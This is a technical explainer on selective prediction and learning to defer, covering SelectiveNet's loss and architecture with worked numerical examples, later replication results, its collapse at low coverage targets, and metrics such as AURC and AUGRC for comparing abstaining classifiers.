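# SelectiveNet and learning to defer: trading coverage for risk, and why a selection threshold does not control generated candidates

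## What selective prediction and deferral decide

In selective prediction, a machine learning model may decline to answer. An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when it does little better than guess. A selective classifier answers some inputs and returns "don't know" on the rest, ideally including most of those it would have gotten wrong. Learning to defer is a related approach in which the system hands difficult inputs to a person or another model, whose answer then counts as the system's. The usual motivating case is medical diagnosis, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a delay. Older papers call selective prediction "classification with a reject option", where "reject" means "abstain".

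The idea goes back to the 1950s, but much of the current vocabulary comes from work since 2010. For example, *SelectiveNet* (2019), by Geifman and El-Yaniv, describes a neural network that jointly learns to predict and to reject.

### The predictor and the selection function

Formally, a selective model is a pair (f, g). The predictor f maps an input x to an answer. The selection function g maps the same input to 1 or 0: on a 1 the system releases f(x), and on a 0 it abstains. (Some authors let g take values in between, as the probability of release.) Two numbers describe how such a pair performs. The first is coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers:

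φ(g) = E[g(x)]

Here E stands for the average over the distribution that the inputs come from. The second is selective risk, the average loss on the answered inputs:

R(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / φ(g)

In this formula, y is the true answer and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying by g(x) removes the withheld cases from the sum, and dividing by coverage gives the average loss over released answers. If g is 1 everywhere, selective risk is the ordinary error rate. Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone, because a system that answers only one very easy input in a thousand can have a selective risk of zero and still be useless.

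In practice, the system nearly always implements g by computing a score for each input and releasing the answer if the score is at or above a threshold. The most common score for a neural network is the softmax response, named in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). The last layer of a typical classifier, the softmax, turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, one per class, and the softmax response is the largest of them. If a network gives "cat" 0.93 and spreads the remaining 0.07 over other animals, the score is 0.93.

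It's tempting to read that 0.93 as a 93% chance of being right. It may be nothing of the kind, and Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that for this purpose it needn't be. The score only has to put the inputs in a good order. Suppose a network overstates its confidence everywhere, but in a way that keeps the order intact. The thresholds then need different values, and the sets of released answers stay exactly the same. (Sign conventions vary. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, writes the rule the other way round, with release when the score is at or below the threshold.)

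### Ten cases in order

Suppose ten inputs are ranked by score, from most to least trusted, and the model is wrong on those at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10. Lowering the threshold releases the inputs one at a time in rank order, and the selective risk changes as follows.

| Coverage | Errors among released | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 3 of 9 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
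| 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 2 of 7 | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0% |
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In the table, risk falls overall as coverage falls, but it rises between 60% and 40% coverage because the two cases that drop out were both correct and the confident mistake at rank 4 stays in. A stricter threshold reduces errors per answer only to the extent that the score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

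The last column shows the best that any ranking could do with the same ten answers. Write a for the accuracy at full coverage (here 0.6) and c for the coverage. A share a of all cases is correct, so a released set of size c can contain at most a share a of correct answers, and of course no more than c. Dividing by c gives the highest possible accuracy on the released answers:

min(1, a/c)

A perfect ranking reaches this figure by releasing every correct answer before any wrong one. Accuracy stays at 100% until coverage exceeds a, and every answer released after that is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective classifiers with this curve and calls the shortfall below it the selective classification gap. In the example, the gap is zero at 80% coverage and 16.7 percentage points at 60%.

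Part of that gap may be impossible to close. The bound can be reached only if something in the input separates the answers that will be right from those that will be wrong. If every input had the same 60% chance of a correct answer, all rankings would be equally good and accuracy would stay at 60% at every coverage. Real data lies between these extremes, so Rabanser and Papernot count label noise as a source of the gap separate from bad ranking.

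### Three ways to state the goal

A risk-coverage curve shows the available operating points but not which one to use. There are three standard ways to choose one.

The oldest approach assigns a loss to abstaining. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention d. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer when 1 − p is less than d, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − d. This is Chow's rule. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) work through the two-class case with d = 0.2, where the system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. They also observe that the rule doesn't require the exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes".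 With two classes and a d of 0.5 or more, the system never does better by abstaining, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

The trouble is where the price comes from. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask the reader to imagine setting costs for an autopilot that disengages, against costs for one that steers wrongly. Many users find it easier to name a limit. One kind of limit fixes the coverage: answer at least a share c of the inputs, and make the selective risk as small as possible. This suits a clinic whose doctors can review a fifth of the scans and no more, and it is the goal that SelectiveNet trains for. The other fixes the risk: keep the error rate on released answers at or below a target r*, and answer as many inputs as possible. In symbols:

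- Price per abstention: minimise E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x) + d · (1 − g(x))].
- Fixed coverage: minimise R(f, g) subject to φ(g) ≥ c.
- Fixed risk: maximise φ(g) subject to R(f, g) ≤ r*.

On the ten cases, a required coverage of 60% means releasing the top six, with a risk of 16.7%. A risk limit of 25% allows eight. If each abstention carries a penalty of 0.2 and each error a penalty of 1, releasing only three gives the lowest total, 1.4 (seven abstentions and no errors), compared with 1.8 for releasing six and 4 for releasing all ten. If the abstention penalty doubles to 0.4, releasing six gives the lowest total.

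Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that one strategy solves all three problems. It uses the predictor with the lowest expected loss on each input, computes that expected loss (the conditional risk), and releases the answer when the risk is below a cut-off. To see why this works for fixed coverage, suppose a system released its answer to one input but withheld its answer to an equally common input with a lower conditional risk. Swapping the two would lower the selective risk without changing coverage, so the best rule releases the answers with the lowest conditional risk first. If many inputs have a conditional risk exactly at the cut-off, the system may have to release answers to a random subset of them to meet its target.

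The three differ in where they put the cut-off. With a fixed penalty for withholding an answer, the cut-off equals the penalty. With fixed coverage, it is whatever value lets through the required share of inputs. With fixed risk, it usually lies above the target, because selective risk is an average and low-risk answers can offset high-risk ones. Suppose the risk limit is 10%, and half of all inputs carry a 2% chance of error while the other half carry 18%. Releasing everything gives an average of exactly 10%, so the optimal rule releases everything, including the 18% cases. Someone who needs to limit the risk of each answer can set a penalty instead, or put a cut-off directly on the conditional risk.

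### From known probabilities to learned ones

The version with a fixed penalty for rejection began with character recognition. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) treated rejection as one of the decisions a machine could make. Franc and his co-authors wrote that they knew of no earlier formal definition of the fixed-coverage goal, but *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the best classifier for a limited rate of abstention as well as for a fixed penalty. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that, under the optimal rule, the error rate can be calculated directly from the reject function, which is the share of inputs rejected at each cut-off. If the cut-off rises from a 10% to an 11% chance of error, the system answers a small group of inputs it previously rejected,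 and between 10% and 11% of those answers are wrong. Adding up the errors from all such groups gives the total error.

All of this assumes the probabilities are known, but a real system has to learn them, or something that stands in for them, from a limited number of examples. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the name "selective classification" for this problem and set out to map which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach. They began with an extreme case, in which some rule in a known class labels every input correctly and the learner must be certain to make no errors on the inputs it answers. Their strategy keeps every rule in the class that fits all the training examples and answers only where those rules agree. The true rule is one of them, so a unanimous answer has to be right.

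For a finite class of rules, the share of inputs this strategy rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples, and no other error-free strategy answers more. For infinite classes, the guarantee can fail. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution on which any error-free learner of linear classifiers (rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary) must reject every input. They also remarked that their optimal selection function does not come from thresholding a confidence score. This is consistent with the later result about cut-offs, which assumes known probabilities. When the system has only a sample, thresholding a score is a practical choice that may fall short of the best rule.

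A model can be unreliable on an input for different reasons. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) separates ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the training labels contain mistakes, from novelty, where the input resembles little or nothing in the training data. Chow's rule addresses ambiguity, so novelty needs a different check. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey by Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), gives the example of a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than any it was trained on. A softmax response can be high for such a patient because the network's class probabilities must sum to 1, even when it has seen nothing similar.

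### Abstaining and deferring

When a system abstains, it gives no answer, and selective risk doesn't measure what happens to the input afterwards. If the system defers instead, it returns someone else's answer as its own output, and that answer can also be wrong.

If the system releases its answers for the top six of the ten cases and abstains on the other four, it makes one error in six answers and leaves four people waiting. If it instead defers those four to a doctor who gets three of them right, all ten people get an answer and two of the answers are wrong, a combined error rate of 20% compared with 40% for the model alone. Coverage, the share of inputs on which the system releases its own answer, is 60% either way. If the doctor gets only one of the four right, as the model did, the combined error rate is 40%, so deferring uses the doctor's time without reducing errors. Whether to defer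 an input therefore depends on the expert's accuracy on it as well as the model's.

The expert may be a person or a machine. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe systems that answer most inputs with a predictor that uses few measurements and pass the difficult remainder to one that uses more. The designer cannot retrain a human expert and can usually consult her on only a limited number of cases. She may also have information that the model lacks, such as a further test result.

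### Generating, picking and releasing

So far the predictor has produced one answer per input, as in the standard pipeline Rabanser describes. There, a model computes a prediction and an uncertainty estimate, and a selection function returns or rejects the prediction. A language model can instead produce many answers to the same question because it draws its words partly at random, and this adds steps before the selection function runs.

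Picture a system asked in what year a certain bridge opened. First the generator, the model that produces possible answers, writes five of them: 1931, 1932, 1931, 1937, 1931. These five are the candidate set. Next a reranker, the rule that picks one candidate, takes the most frequent, 1931. Last, the selection function compares a score with a threshold. If the score is the share of candidates that agree with the pick, it is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 releases "1931" and a threshold of 0.8 withholds it. The threshold acts only at this last step, when the candidates already exist. (A candidate need not be a finished answer. It can also be a partial solution or a proposed action.)

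The word "coverage" causes confusion because two neighbouring fields use it for other things. One is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels for each input. There, coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label, and the user chooses that rate in advance. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues turn the method into a selective classifier for two-class problems by releasing an answer only when the set contains exactly one label. Suppose the chosen rate is 90%, and out of 100 inputs, 60 receive a single label and 40 receive both. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so the ten or so errors all fall among the 60 single labels. Conformal coverage is 90%, but selective coverage is 60%, and the error rate on the released answers is about 16.7%, well above the 10% a reader might expect.

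In work on repeated sampling from language models, coverage usually means the share of questions for which at least one of k generated candidates is correct, also called pass@k. Drawing more candidates cannot lower it. A question counts as covered in this sense even if the reranker picks a wrong candidate or the system releases no answer.

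## How SelectiveNet learns to predict and reject together

An engineer can add a reject option after training or during it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the first approach sequential. The engineer trains an ordinary predictor on all the data, using any standard method, and then fits a rule for rejecting some of its answers. Thresholding the softmax response is an example. In the simultaneous approach, the engineer trains the predictor and the selection function together. SelectiveNet uses this approach, and Geifman and El-Yaniv credit the idea to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016).

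### Why train the two together

The SelectiveNet paper uses an exam analogy to motivate joint training. The exam has ten questions, one for each topic in the course, and students choose five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. If both have the same time to study, Alice should know her five topics better and get the higher grade.

A neural network may not be in Alice's position. In the optimal strategy that Franc and his co-authors derived, the predictor gives the best possible answer on every input, including those the system then rejects. A learner that could reach this predictor would gain nothing by neglecting the hard cases. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023) proves a similar result for models that predict a number. If the family of models includes one that gives the true average outcome for every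 input, then training on all the data, without accounting for rejection, leads to the right predictor as the data grow. Joint training can do better only when the family contains no such model.

A model with limited capacity can do better when it is trained only on the inputs it will answer. As a crude example, suppose 70% of inputs are type A, with a true value of 10, and 30% are type B, with a true value of 20, and the model can output only one number. Trained on all inputs with squared loss, it outputs the average, 13. If the system then abstains on type B, it still has a squared error of 9 on every type A input. A model trained on type A alone outputs 10 and has no error on those inputs. If the model could output a different number for each type, it would learn 10 and 20 from the full data, and including type B in training would not increase its error on type A.

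A network with millions of parameters is very different from a model with one output, but it still learns from a finite sample, and the theorem describes what happens as the sample grows. Experiments therefore have to test whether joint training helps in practice.

### One body and three heads

SelectiveNet can use almost any standard network as its main body. The body's last layer turns each input into a list of numbers called the representation (512 numbers in the image experiments), which three output heads take as input.

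- The prediction head, f, gives the answer. For classification it is a softmax layer, and for predicting a quantity it is a single linear unit.
- The selection head, g, ends in one unit with a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its output, the selection value, is SelectiveNet's score.
- The auxiliary head, h, has the same task as the prediction head. It exists only for training, and the engineer discards it afterwards.

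For each input, the trained system computes the prediction f and the selection value g in a single pass. By default, it releases the prediction if g is above 0.5, though in practice engineers reset this threshold after training to get the coverage they want.

### The loss, and one batch worked by hand

Training adjusts a neural network's weights after each small batch of examples, in the direction that lowers a loss. The loss must change smoothly with the weights, so during training g outputs a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. In classification, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class.

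For a batch of m examples, the estimated coverage is the average selection value, and the estimated selective risk is the average loss weighted by those values:

φ̂ = (1/m) · Σ g(xᵢ)

r̂ = Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) · g(xᵢ) / Σ g(xᵢ)

With a coverage target c, the full loss is:

L = α · [r̂ + λ · max(0, c − φ̂)²] + (1 − α) · (1/m) · Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The bracket holds the selective risk plus a penalty for coverage below the target. Without the penalty, the network could lower its selective risk by answering only the easiest images. Exceeding the target needs no penalty, and has none, because answering extra hard images already raises the selective risk. The last term is the auxiliary head's average loss over the whole batch. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, which they found large enough to hold coverage in place during training, and α to 0.5, which they did not tune.

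Take a batch of four images and a target of 0.7.

| Image | Probability of correct class | Loss | Selection value | Loss × selection value | Weight in selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 16.7% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 8.3% |

The selection values add up to 2.4, so coverage is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The weighted losses add up to 1.07, so the selective risk is 1.07/2.4 = 0.446. Coverage is 0.1 below the target, so the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, and the selective risk plus the penalty is 0.766. If the auxiliary head has the same four losses as the prediction head, its average loss is 3.3/4 = 0.825. The total loss is then 0.5 × 0.766 + 0.5 × 0.825, or about 0.795.

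The last column of the table shows how much weight each image has in training the prediction head. In ordinary training, each image would have a weight of 25%. Here the prediction head learns mainly from images 1 and 2, and image 4 has a third of its usual influence.

The selection values change too. Differentiating the bracket with respect to a single selection value shows that training lowers it when that image's loss is above

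r̂ + 2λ · φ̂ · (c − φ̂)

and raises it when the loss is below. (This treats each value as free to move by itself, whereas in a real network they all depend on the same weights. Once coverage reaches the target, the second term is zero.) In the example the cut-off is 0.446 + 3.84 = 4.29, higher than any of the four losses, so for now all four selection values rise. Suppose the values for images 3 and 4 reach 0.6 and 0.32. Coverage is then 0.68, selective risk is 0.555, and the cut-off has dropped to 1.43. Image 3 continues to rise and image 4 starts to fall. In this way the penalty first brings coverage close to the target, and after that images compete for places according to their losses.

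### Why there is an auxiliary head

If α were 1, there would be no auxiliary loss. Early in training, the network has no useful features, so an image may have a lower loss than other images largely by chance. Its selection value then rises and the others fall. Images with low selection values have little influence on the weights, so their losses stay high and their selection values stay low. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe this as overfitting to the wrong subset of the training data, because the network concentrates on a share c of the examples before it has built accurate low-level features.

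The auxiliary head interrupts this loop because it learns from every image equally. In the worked batch, image 4 has 8.3% of the weight in the selective risk but 25% in the auxiliary loss. With α at 0.5, its combined weight is about 17%, enough for the body to keep learning from it. But Geifman and El-Yaniv report poor selective risk when α is very small, as one would expect when nearly all the training signal goes to a head that the engineer later discards.

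*SelectiveNet* calls the auxiliary head "essential", but later results from a different setting suggest a smaller benefit. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) used a loss based on SelectiveNet's to train a network that predicts a number, puts an interval around it and abstains on some inputs. Across 18 tabular datasets, removing the auxiliary heads raised the error at 50% coverage by a median of 2.0%, with increases on 14 datasets. The change ranged from a 37% decrease to a 41% increase, so for small networks on tabular data the head usually helps a little and sometimes hurts.

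### The 2019 experiments

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet on three image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as "ship" and "frog". SVHN has about 73,000 training images and 26,000 test images of photographed house-number digits. For Cats vs. Dogs, they trained on 20,000 photographs and tested on 5,000. For all three, the main body was a version of VGG-16, a standard image network from 2014, with a smaller final section adapted to small pictures.

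They trained a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage target and compared it with two ways of ranking the answers of an ordinary classifier with the same body. One was the softmax response. The other, MC-dropout, runs the network 100 times on each image, each time with a random half of its units switched off, and ranks an answer lower the more the outputs vary. The two rankings performed almost identically on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the table shows only the softmax response. The figures are percentage error rates on the released answers.

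| Coverage | CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet | CIFAR-10, softmax response | SVHN, SelectiveNet | SVHN, softmax response | Cats vs. Dogs, SelectiveNet | Cats vs. Dogs, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.16 | 4.55 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| 90% | 2.43 | 2.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.43 | 1.78 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
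| 75% | 0.48 | 0.63 | – | – | – | – |
| 70% | 0.32 | 0.42 | – | – | – | – |

SelectiveNet had the lower error everywhere except on SVHN at 95% coverage, where there was no gain. Its large relative improvements correspond to small differences in the number of errors. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, the system answers 7,000 test images, and the 24% improvement, from 0.42% error to 0.32%, means about 22 errors instead of 29. On Cats vs. Dogs at 80% coverage, the 48% improvement means 14 errors instead of 27.

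The fourth test was a regression task, predicting the compressive strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. It used 1,030 samples and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. MC-dropout was the only baseline, because softmax response doesn't apply to a network without a softmax layer. At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet's mean squared error was 27.94, compared with 33.70 for MC-dropout, a reduction of 17%. At 50% coverage, the reduction was 7%.

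These results date from 2019. In *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks*, Salem, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) retrained SelectiveNet on the concrete data and got an error of 18.59 at 70% coverage, about a third lower than the original result. They attribute the improvement to a learning rate that falls during training, where the original kept it constant. Some of the improvement may come from how they split the data, but it is roughly twice the original gap between the two methods.

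Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested their own implementation of SelectiveNet on images in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, SelectiveNet kept its advantage, with 0.42% error compared with 0.55% for softmax response on an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet100, a harder dataset with 100 classes of photographs, the ordinary classifier did better at 80% coverage, with 4.99% error compared with 6.00% for SelectiveNet. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* and found no clear winner.

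### A different predictor for each target

Moving a threshold on the softmax response changes which labels the system releases but not the labels themselves. SelectiveNet's coverage target comes into play earlier, during training, where it affects how much each image counts. Two networks trained for 70% and 90% coverage have different weights and can give the same photograph different labels. (Once training is over, SelectiveNet's own threshold is like any other.)

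To look for signs of this in the representation, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared a SelectiveNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 70% coverage with an ordinary classifier. They plotted each image's 512 numbers using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. In the ordinary classifier's plot, the ten classes form fairly distinct clusters, which include the images the system would reject. In SelectiveNet's plot, most rejected images lie in one central cluster. Rejected airplanes, ships and birds overlap, as do rejected cats, dogs, deer, horses and frogs.

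They consider it plausible that SelectiveNet spends less of its capacity on telling rejected images apart, leaving more for the images it answers. Having the rejected images in one place may also make it easier for the selection head to identify them. A t-SNE plot is weak evidence on its own, since it can distort distances and shows only one network of each kind. But the pattern is what we would expect from the loss, and it appears even though the auxiliary head was still learning to classify every image.

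A more direct test used five CIFAR-10 networks, each trained for a different target coverage from 70% to 90%. Geifman and El-Yaniv adjusted each network's threshold to produce each of the five coverages. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 70% had an error rate of 0.32%, compared with 0.51% for the one trained for 90%. The latter did no better than an ordinary classifier with softmax response, which had an error rate of 0.42%. The choice of target mattered, at least across a gap that wide. Differences between neighbouring targets were mostly within the noise. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a slightly lower error rate than the one trained for 80%.

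In the opposite mismatch, the network trained for 70% coverage had an error rate of 2.65% when its threshold accepted 90% of images. That is worse than the 2.43% of the network trained for 90%, but better than the ordinary classifier's 2.89%. If SelectiveNet's advantage came only from neglecting hard images, accepting many of them should have eliminated it, so some of the benefit seems to come from a generally better classifier. Feng and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect on ImageNet100, where SelectiveNet reached 86.23% accuracy with no rejection and an ordinary classifier reached 85.68%. They argue that SelectiveNet and similar methods succeed because they produce better classifiers, and that the selection head itself is a poor source of scores.

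To test whether joint training helps, Rubi and Katz trained a predictor on all inputs, froze its weights, and then trained only the selection part. At 50% coverage, the frozen version's error was a median of 5.6% higher than with joint training, and it was higher on 15 of 18 datasets. The difference ranged from 20% lower to 54% higher. This is probably the best evidence that letting rejection shape the predictor helps in practice, though it comes from regression with small networks, where the argument about limited models applies most easily.

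Joint training makes the model less accurate if the user later wants an answer to every input. When Rubi and Katz made their jointly trained models answer all inputs, the root mean squared error was a median of 4.4% higher than for a model trained without abstention. The extra heads alone accounted for only 0.6%. Most of the rest came from training the model for the inputs it expected to accept.

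Training a separate SelectiveNet for each coverage target also multiplies training time. Feng and colleagues report that each network took 2.75 days to train on ImageNet100 with an older graphics card. At that rate, ten targets would take about four weeks on one card, whereas a classifier with a threshold on its softmax response needs only one network for all ten.

### Collapse at low coverage

The lowest coverage target in Geifman and El-Yaniv's image experiments was 70%. There is little reason to go lower on CIFAR-10, where the error at 70% is already a fraction of a percent. ImageNet100 leaves more room for improvement, and Feng and colleagues trained SelectiveNets on it for targets down to 10%, with three runs per target.

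| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Same network, softmax response as score | Ordinary classifier, softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05% | 0.85% | 1.08% |
| 40% | 0.58% | 0.53% | 0.77% |
| 30% | 1.04% | 0.64% | 0.60% |
| 20% | 48.87% | 47.10% | 0.60% |
| 10% | 99.00% | 99.00% | 0.20% |

SelectiveNet's error rate falls as coverage drops to 40%, rises slightly at 30%, and then rises sharply at lower coverage. With 100 equally common classes, random guessing would be wrong 99% of the time.

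The middle column uses the same trained networks but ignores the selection head and ranks images by softmax response. If the selection head had merely been choosing the wrong images, this would have fixed the results. It made almost no difference at 20% and none at 10%, so the predictor itself had failed. The ordinary classifier performed well on the same task.

Feng and colleagues hypothesize that the network can disregard most of the training images with little increase in the loss, by giving them selection values near zero. The arithmetic of the penalty supports this. In the cut-off derived above, the term 2λ · φ̂ · (c − φ̂) is the amount by which an image's loss can exceed the current selective risk before training starts to lower the image's selection value. With λ at 32, this allowance is never more than 16c². For a 70% target it can reach 7.84. An untrained network that spreads its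 probability evenly over 100 classes has a loss of about 4.6 on every image, so this allowance is large enough to keep images selected while the network learns to classify them. The allowance is at most 0.64 for a 20% target and 0.16 for a 10% target, so training starts to lower the selection value of images that are only slightly harder than the current average.

The auxiliary head offers only partial protection because it keeps the body learning from all images, while the prediction head's own weights are trained only through the selective risk. If the selection values concentrate on very few images, the prediction head has almost nothing to learn from, however good the representation is. The error of exactly 99.00% in every run at 10% coverage would also fit a numerical breakdown, since the selective risk divides by coverage and becomes unstable as coverage approaches zero. In both explanations,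 the failure starts with selection values that are too low. Two other methods in the same study, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training, treat abstention as an extra class and use no coverage target in training. Their errors at 10% coverage were 0.80% and 0.32%.

### Making the selection binary in training

SelectiveNet also treats selection differently in training and in use. In the worked batch, image 3 has a selection value of 0.4, so training counts 40% of its loss. In use, with a threshold of 0.5, the system doesn't answer image 3 at all. Image 4 is also partly counted in training and left unanswered in use. The batch therefore has a coverage of 0.6 and a selective risk of 0.446 in training, but in use the system would answer two of the four images, with an average loss of 0.15.

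Salem and colleagues designed Gumbel-softmax selective networks to close this gap. The networks treat the selection value as a probability and use it to randomly accept or reject each training image. An image with a value of 0.4 is accepted with probability 0.4, and its loss counts fully if it is accepted and not at all if it is rejected.

A random yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. If a tiny change in the weights moves the probability from 0.40 to 0.41, the decision usually stays the same, so training gets no information about which way to adjust the weights. A known technique, the Gumbel-softmax trick, solves this. It takes the logarithm of each option's probability, log g for "select" and log(1 − g) for "abstain", adds independent random noise from the Gumbel distribution to each, and chooses the larger sum. This noise makes the probability of choosing "select" exactly g. All the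 randomness is now in the added noise, and the rest is an ordinary calculation on g, except for the final step of choosing the larger sum.

The method handles that last step differently in the two passes. The forward pass, which computes the loss, uses the hard choice. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, replaces the choice with a softmax of the two sums divided by a number called the temperature. Suppose g is 0.4 and the noise is 0.9 for "select" and 0.1 for "abstain". The sums are −0.02 and −0.41, so the image is selected and the forward pass uses a 1. The backward pass uses 0.60 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1. A higher temperature gives smoother gradients but takes the softmax further from the hard choice, so training starts with a high temperature and gradually lowers it. In the concrete experiment, the temperature starts at 30 and shrinks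 by 1.5% every five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It is still about 2.7 after 800 epochs, so the gradients remain fairly smooth to the end.

Salem and colleagues compared SelectiveNet with binary selection over five runs each, using the same auxiliary head and training budget. On the concrete data at 70% coverage, the mean squared error was 18.59 for SelectiveNet and 16.17 for binary selection, but the spread between runs was about as large as the difference. On California house prices, where the spread was much smaller, the average error at 70% coverage was about $39,700 for SelectiveNet and $36,600 for binary selection. The gap was smaller on house prices in Ames, Iowa, at $10,700 and $10,400. Binary selection had lower error on all three regression datasets at every coverage below 100%.

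The gains on ImageNet100 were modest. At 90% coverage, accuracy was 89.76%, compared with 88.68% for SelectiveNet, and at 60% and 50% coverage the two methods were equally accurate. The comparison stops at 50% coverage, well above the point where SelectiveNet collapsed in Feng and colleagues' runs, so it doesn't show whether binary selection would prevent the collapse. The new method keeps the same coverage penalty, so it has the same small allowance at low targets.

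## Choosing the score and comparing methods

On ImageNet100, SelectiveNet had a slightly lower error rate than an ordinary classifier at 50% coverage and a higher one at 80%. When two risk-coverage curves cross like this, the better method depends on the coverage the user needs. Researchers developing new scores usually want a comparison that doesn't depend on one coverage, so they reduce the whole curve to a single number. They use several such numbers, and the choice among them sometimes changes which method ranks best.

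### Reducing the curve to one number

The most common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for a test set of N cases:

AURC = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the selective risk when the system releases only its i most trusted answers. In the ten-case example, with errors at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10, the selective risks are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.2, 0.167, 0.286, 0.25, 0.333 and 0.4. Their average, the AURC, is 0.189. A perfect ranking would put the four errors last and have an AURC of 0.113.

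AURC depends on how many errors a model makes as well as on how well the score ranks them. A more accurate model therefore tends to get a lower AURC even if its ranking is no better, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out. One remedy is to subtract the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same answers, which gives the excess AURC, or E-AURC. The E-AURC equals the average selective classification gap over all coverages, and is 0.076 in the example.

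Subtraction doesn't completely remove the effect of accuracy. If a score ranks answers at random, the selective risk is the same at every coverage, so the AURC equals the model's error rate. On a large test set, the E-AURC of a random ranking is −a · ln a, where a is the accuracy. That is 0.31 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.05 for one with 95%, although the scores are equally useless. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) therefore divides the E-AURC by its value for a random ranking. The resulting normalised AURC (NAURC) is 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one. The ten cases have an NAURC of 0.26.

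Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, raise an objection that applies to all three measures. An error near the top of the ranking counts more than one lower down, because it stays among the released answers at almost every coverage and, at low coverage, is divided by a very small number of answers. In the example, the error at rank 4 contributes 0.110 to the AURC of 0.189, and the error at rank 10 contributes 0.010. In a test set of 10,000 cases, an error ranked first counts about 14 times as much as one in the middle.

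This weighting can favour the worse ranking. The table shows three ways to rank ten answers, four of which are wrong. A misordered pair is a wrong answer ranked above a right one.

| Ranks of the four errors | Misordered pairs | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9, 10 (the running example) | 4 | 0.189 | 0.14 |
| 4, 8, 9, 10 | 3 | 0.174 | 0.13 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 | 0.167 | 0.14 |

The ranking in the last row has more misordered pairs than the one above it, but a lower AURC.

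AUGRC, the measure Traub and colleagues propose, is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Generalised risk is the number of released errors divided by the number of all inputs, including those on which the system abstains. With six of the ten answers released and one of them wrong, the selective risk is 1/6 and the generalised risk is 1/10. Averaging the generalised risk over all coverages gives the AUGRC. To interpret it, draw two inputs at random and set the threshold at the score of the second. The AUGRC is the probability that the system releases a wrong answer to the first. On a large test set it equals

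AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)²

AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one has the higher score. The first term is the cost of bad ranking, and the second is what remains with a perfect ranking. Improving either the accuracy or the ranking always lowers the total. (With only ten cases the steps are coarse, and the formula gives 0.12 for the running example instead of 0.14.)

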